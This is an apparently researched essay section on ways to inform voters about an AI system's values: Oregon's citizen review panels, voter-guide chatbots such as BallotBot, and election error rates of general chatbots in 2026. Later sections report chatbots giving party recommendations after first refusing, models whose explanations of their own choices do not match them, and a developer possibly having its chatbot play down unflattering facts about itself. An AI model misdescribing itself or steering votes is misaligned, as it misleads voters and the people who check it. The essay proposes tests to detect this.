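Even a large mini-public on value profiles would teach only a few hundred people. Since 2010, Oregon has tried to reach other voters by sending every voter a page that a citizens' panel has written about a ballot measure. More recently, researchers have built chatbots that answer voters' questions about what is on the ballot. Researchers have tested both methods on thousands of voters, but never with a profile of an AI's values.

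### How Oregon's panels work

*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure, called the Citizens' Initiative Review. A state commission picks a measure from the coming ballot and hires a non-governmental organisation to run the panel. The organisation recruits 20 to 24 registered voters at random, while making sure the group resembles the electorate. Over four or five days, the panel questions campaigners on both sides and experts from universities, public agencies and other organisations, and discusses the measure in small groups.

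They then write one page with the most important facts and the strongest accurate arguments for and against the measure. Oregon prints it in the official Voters' Pamphlet, which goes to every registered voter. The page neither endorses nor rejects the measure, as the Democracy Fund points out, so readers still have to decide for themselves. Gastil (2014), in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, sees this as an advantage over endorsements, because readers gain knowledge they can use independently.

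Oregon relies on private money to hold each review, according to the Scholars Strategy Network. If an AI company paid for a panel to review a measure about AI, voters would have the same doubts about the panel's page in the official pamphlet as they might have about Meta's forums.

### What readers learned

Gastil and colleagues pooled experiments on 13 reviews held in five states between 2010 and 2018. In the month before each election, the researchers randomly chose which voters saw the panel's page. The voters then judged whether statements about the measure were true or false and said how sure they were. The pooled data cover 10,872 voters and 82 statements.

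Without the page, 44 per cent of answers were correct. The page raised this by about 10 percentage points, mostly through a fall of about 8 points in wrong answers. (The paper also puts the readers' score at "about 60%", which doesn't fit a 10-point gain. Its main estimate, an odds ratio of 1.45, implies about 53 per cent.) In the forums on chatbots, by contrast, people mostly replaced "don't know" with a correct answer.

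The panel's page also did better than the state's official guide. On six measures, people who read only the page got 50 per cent of answers right, against 44 per cent for people who read only the guide. On a slightly different set of measures, people who read both scored about 60 per cent and people who read only the guide scored 49 per cent, so the page seems to add something the guide lacks. Gastil and colleagues suggest that state officials write in technical language because they are anxious to stay neutral. An official summary of an AI's values could easily be too technical as well.

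Of the 69 statements that enough people had judged, readers of the page did significantly better on 33 and significantly worse on three. The three worse results could be due to chance, which would produce one or two that bad even if the page had no effect (69 × 0.025 ≈ 1.7). None of the three remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, whereas 21 of the gains did.

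The evidence on votes is thinner and comes mainly from the first official review, which considered a measure on mandatory minimum prison sentences in 2010. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review*, by Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues, reports an experiment in which the page changed readers' knowledge, how they balanced competing values, and how they intended to vote. According to a summary by Gastil, readers became more opposed to the measure. A telephone survey of voters gave mixed results.

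The later, pooled analysis found no gain in knowledge from that first page. If that's right, the page changed votes without making people better informed about the facts the researchers tested. That wouldn't necessarily be bad, since a reader can find an argument convincing without learning anything new. But it means researchers can't use a change in votes to measure knowledge.

### Facts that favour the other side

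A page that informs only the people who already like its contents would be of little use. Gastil and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans gained similar amounts of knowledge on average, but each party's supporters might have learned only the facts that suited them.

To check, the researchers examined 18 statements about labelling genetically modified food, from reviews in Oregon and Colorado. Without the page, Democrats clearly knew more than Republicans about three of them. Republicans gained more from the page than Democrats did on one of the three, but this result did not hold after correction for multiple tests. The page did not widen the Democrats' lead on any of the three.

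Gastil and colleagues conclude that, if anything, voters tended to correct their biases, but one uncertain result is weak evidence for that. The evidence does count against the fear that readers reject facts they don't like, at least on a subject like food labelling, which is not among the most partisan issues in America. The researchers expect the reviews to work best where mistaken beliefs have not yet become part of an ideology. Beliefs about the politics of chatbots may already be becoming so, given that Republicans perceive a stronger slant than Democrats do.

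Readers also learned more if they believed ordinary people could solve problems by talking. The difference was modest, so sceptics could still learn from the page.

### How many people read it

Gastil and colleagues report that more than 40 per cent of Oregon voters seek out the panel's page in the pamphlet. According to the Democracy Fund, nearly half knew about the panels' explanations in autumn 2012. These figures are probably too high. *The Citizens' Initiative Review*, a set of slides filed with the Oregon legislature, gives response rates of 9 per cent for the 2010 telephone survey and 4 per cent for the 2012 one, and people who agree to answer a survey about an election are probably more likely than others to read a voters' pamphlet.

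If 40 per cent of voters read the page and each gained 10 points, the electorate's average would rise by 4 points. If only 20 per cent read it, the average would rise by 2. Even 2 points could be worth having in a close vote, and the state already pays to print and post the pamphlet.

### What a page on an AI's values might contain

Suppose that a state votes on whether its benefits office should adopt Model X, the imaginary chatbot from earlier. A panel's page might read:

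> We are 24 voters, chosen at random, and we met for five days. We questioned the company, the benefits office, campaigners on both sides and two independent testers. Public money paid for our work. The testers used version 3.1 of the AI system, set up as the benefits office would use it, in May 2026. They asked 600 questions about the rules, and it answered 540 correctly. In 100 conversations about whether benefits should be higher, it argued yes in 45, argued no in 15 and took no side in 40. It gave religious and non-religious claimants the same help. The best reason to vote yes is that claimants now wait weeks for an answer that is often wrong. The best reason to vote no is that a public service should not argue for higher benefits, even occasionally. We could not find out whether the next version will behave in the same way.

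A page like this would spare voters most of the work of reading a profile, because the panel would already have turned averages into counts, left out the entries on leisure and family, and connected the rest to the decision. Unlike a coloured label, the page could also print the best arguments for and against a leaning.

The power to leave things out is also the main danger, because a panel that printed only four entries from a profile of, say, 50 could hide a serious slant without writing anything false. The state could reduce this risk by publishing the whole profile online and letting both campaigns comment on the panel's selection. The panel would also depend heavily on its witnesses, because few people outside an AI company can test a model thoroughly.

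Timing is harder to fix, because a pamphlet has to go to the printer weeks before the election and the company might update the model in the meantime. The contract could require the state to start with the version the panel studied and repeat the tests before switching to another. Organisers should also test a draft of the page on several hundred voters, using true or false questions, so they can rewrite any sentence that leaves people worse informed.

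### A chatbot for the voter guide

Unlike a written page, a chatbot can answer readers' questions. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher built one for California's November 2024 ballot, which included measures on the minimum wage, rent control and sentences for theft and drug crimes. When a voter asked a question, the system found the relevant passages in the official voter guide and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to write an answer. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.

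In October 2024, 1,463 California voters took a quiz about one of the three measures. Half had BallotBot open beside the questions, and the other half had the guide itself. Two of the five questions were basic, with answers near the start of the guide, and the other three required people to look further. The researchers surveyed participants again about a week later, without either tool, and once more after the election. In the table, the BallotBot figures are the guide group's average plus the chatbot's estimated effect.

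| Outcome | Guide (%) | BallotBot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions correct, tool open | 82.1 | 81.2 |
| In-depth questions correct, tool open | 75.7 | 89.4 |
| Questions correct a week later, no tool | 66.2 | 65.9 |
| Reported voting on the measure | 85.0 | 84.3 |

BallotBot more than halved errors on the in-depth questions, and people answered them about 7 seconds faster. But the quiz mostly tested how well people could find facts, and about 35 per cent of the messages they sent to BallotBot were quiz questions copied and pasted. A week later, the advantage had disappeared. The follow-up was large enough to rule out a lasting gain of more than about 3 points.

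Help that works only while the tool is open can still be useful to someone filling in a postal ballot, who can consult a chatbot while voting and doesn't need to remember the answer the following week. It is less useful to someone who reads about a measure in October and votes at a polling station in November. The experiment also couldn't show whether the two groups had learned anything lasting, because it had no comparison group that received neither the guide nor the chatbot.

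With BallotBot, the researchers' measure of overconfidence (high confidence in wrong answers) also fell, from 24.8 to 11.2 per cent on the in-depth questions. This may be only because people had fewer wrong answers to be confident about. Errors fell by 56 per cent and overconfidence by 55 per cent, so people may have been no better at judging when they were wrong.

People with BallotBot were more curious. They spent 80 per cent longer looking for answers to questions they had chosen themselves, but were no more likely to find them. At the end, 11.6 per cent clicked through to read about another measure, compared with 6.8 per cent of the guide group.

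Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted, but the estimates for votes were imprecise. They were 1, 9 and 9 points towards "yes" on the three measures, each with a margin of error of 11 to 13 points. The pooled estimate is a shift of about 6 points towards "yes", give or take 7. That could easily be chance, but a shift of that size would have changed the result of the minimum wage measure, which lost with 49 per cent of the vote. A state that planned to offer such a chatbot to everyone would want a much larger experiment first.

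### Knowledge or trust?

The political scientist Semra Sevi and colleagues used a chatbot to teach young Americans where the parties stand. Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto, describes their three experiments with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who did not identify with a party. Like the voting advice tools described earlier, the chatbot started from each person's priorities, but it used conversation instead of a questionnaire. It drew its answers from party platforms, speeches and voter guides.

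Knowledge of the parties' positions improved by about 13 percentage points on issues that participants cared about, and by about 4 points on others. Participants' party preferences and voting intentions hardly changed. The larger gain on issues they cared about is encouraging for value profiles, because a voter who cares about privacy could ask a chatbot about that part of a profile and skip the other 49 entries. Macdonald does not report whether the knowledge lasted.

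A third project, Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, describes an experiment in which 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas used either an AI voter guide or their preferred source of election information. The guide drew on data from Ballotpedia, a non-partisan encyclopedia of American elections. Its users rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with the other group, they reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party, and they chose candidates who better matched their policy views.

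None of these outcomes tests knowledge. High ratings for accuracy are especially weak evidence, because people who knew enough to judge the answers would have had little need for the guide. The better match between policy views and candidates is stronger evidence because it concerns what people chose. It would be stronger still if researchers had recorded people's policy views well beforehand, because a chatbot that changed those views could also improve the match.

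The Stanford team plans to work with the non-profit VoteMate to test whether a similar assistant gives voters the knowledge they need. The team also plans to compare the assistant with leading general chatbots on accuracy and neutrality.

### General chatbots before the 2026 midterms

The chatbots in these experiments answered from documents that researchers had chosen, but most people who ask an AI about an election use a general chatbot. In a May 2026 poll by caucusai, 15 per cent of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots (*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). By late October, only 8 per cent told the Pew Research Center that they had looked up election information this way (Wilkins, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, 2026).

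Some of what those voters read was wrong. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models in June 2026 with questions about voting rules in ten states. In English, 12 per cent of answers were outdated or false, and another 16 per cent left out something that a voter needed. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day. GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 per cent of answers accurate and complete, and Muse Spark did worst, with 61 per cent. The average for all six models was 71 per cent in English and 55 per cent in Spanish.

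Other tests gave very different error rates:

- States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found no factual errors at all in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI search in early 2026, down from 7 to 8 per cent the previous autumn.
- Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report that 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated in an October sample. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.
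- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by the evaluation company Forum AI, in which nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections had at least one factual error.

Much of this spread probably comes from what the researchers asked and what they counted as errors. States United asked simple questions about three states and counted only false statements. When it asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, 89 per cent of the answers left out at least one candidate but still counted as accurate. De la Fuente and colleagues counted omissions as errors and chose states whose rules had recently changed or were in dispute. They also questioned five of the six models through an interface for software developers, so voters using the ordinary apps may have received better or worse answers.

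Omissions matter even more when a chatbot explains an AI system's values than when it describes candidates. The chatbot could describe ten entries in a value profile without error and fail to mention the system's one strong slant. An error rate would not reveal this, so anyone testing such a chatbot should also count the important facts it leaves out.

Chatbots had particular difficulty with local detail. The Washington Post asked them to write 3,000 voter guides, and Wilkins reports that they failed to identify the congressional district for an exact address 48 per cent of the time. When they did name a district, it was wrong in 22 per cent of cases, so they were right only about 41 per cent of the time overall (0.52 × 0.78). One guide for Missouri included a Senate seat that was not up for election.

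De la Fuente and colleagues asked models leading questions that assumed false rumours were true, such as that officials had tampered with the voter rolls. In English, no more than 4 per cent of any model's answers endorsed such claims. These were single questions, though, and a user who keeps pressing might get a different response.

### When a chatbot recommends a party

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American voters have begun to treat AI tools as non-partisan researchers that can help guide their choices. But chatbots can also tell people how to vote. The BBC's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election* describes how journalists posed as three fictional voters before an election to the Welsh parliament and asked six chatbots whom to vote for. Some chatbots refused at first, but after follow-up questions, all six recommended one or two parties to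 at least one of the voters.

The test shows that a chatbot's first refusal is a poor guide to what a persistent user will get, so a value profile that recorded only first answers would miss the later recommendations. But the test used only three fictional voters, so it can't show how often this happens or which parties benefit.

A chatbot's recommendation is also harder to check than a voting advice tool's ranking. The tool uses a fixed formula that outsiders can inspect, even if few voters do. Nobody can inspect how a chatbot weighed a voter's concern about housing against their dislike of taxes, and it may weigh them differently the next day. Helping voters judge these recommendations is one of the clearest uses for a value profile, if the profile covers how the chatbot treats parties and candidates.

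### An AI that explains its own values

The experimental chatbots described here all explained topics other than themselves. A voter confused by a chatbot's value profile will probably ask that same chatbot to explain it, because it is already on their phone. An accurate voter guide does not solve the problems this raises.

A chatbot's explanation of its own behavior may be wrong. In the tests described earlier, the reasons models gave for their choices often didn't match the pattern of those choices. States United ran into the same difficulty after Google's AI search began replacing its written answers to election questions with lists of links in February 2026. The researchers asked the AI search why, and its reply mentioned better accuracy, publishers' concerns and making AI search more profitable.

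States United called the mention of money notable. It deserves no extra weight for looking like a frank admission, because nothing suggests that the search tool had access to Google's internal decisions. The tool may have repeated press coverage or produced a plausible guess. The same caution applies to Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics*, in which a news site asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude to respond to criticism of their errors and biases. The replies are samples of what the models write about themselves and can't establish whether the criticism was fair.

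A model's slant can also affect its explanation of that slant. Suppose a profile shows that Model X's answers argue for higher benefits three times as often as they argue against them. If training has led Model X to treat that position as moderate, its explanation may describe its answers as close to the centre, and the voter would then be relying on the judgement that the profile was meant to check.

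A developer could also serve its own interests by instructing its chatbot to play down an unflattering entry in its own profile, or to dwell on one in a rival's. Asking two competing chatbots about the same profile would help voters detect this, since each company has a reason to point out the other's faults. But it would not help them detect a slant that both chatbots share, and most of the chatbots researchers have tested lean the same way.

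### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Limiting a chatbot to approved documents has the most support. BallotBot and Sevi's chatbot both worked this way, and people who used them did better on tests of knowledge. In 11 per cent of exchanges, BallotBot replied that the guide did not contain an answer. But neither team is known to have compared its chatbot with an unrestricted version of the same model, so the experiments support each tool as a whole rather than the restriction in particular. A restricted chatbot can still emphasise some passages over others.

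Citing sources is a weaker safeguard. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between what a model cited and whether its answer was accurate. In States United's tests, ChatGPT gave about ten links per answer but left out candidates. Links help voters who follow them, but a long list can make an incomplete answer look thorough.

Telling people how well they did with a tool may help them judge how useful it is. In the BallotBot experiment, the researchers asked participants how much money they would want for answering one more question. Among people who initially knew little about the measure, those using BallotBot asked for about 6 cents less than those using the guide, but only if they had seen their quiz score. The sums were tiny and the result concerns effort rather than trust, so it is only a lead for further research.

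Nobody appears to have tested any of these safeguards on an AI that explains its own value profile. A first test would not need voters. Researchers could ask Model X to summarise the main findings of a profile, telling it half the time that the profile describes Model X and half the time that it describes a competitor. Because the profile would be identical, more favourable summaries under the model's own name would be due to the name. About 200 summaries under each name would be enough to detect a rise from 10 to 20 per cent in the share that left out the profile's strongest slant.

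Until such tests exist, the safest approach would be to combine the two methods. A citizens' panel would write the page, and a chatbot built on a different company's model would answer questions using only that page and the published test results. The pamphlet could print the chatbot's web address beside the measure so that voters could use it while filling in their ballots.
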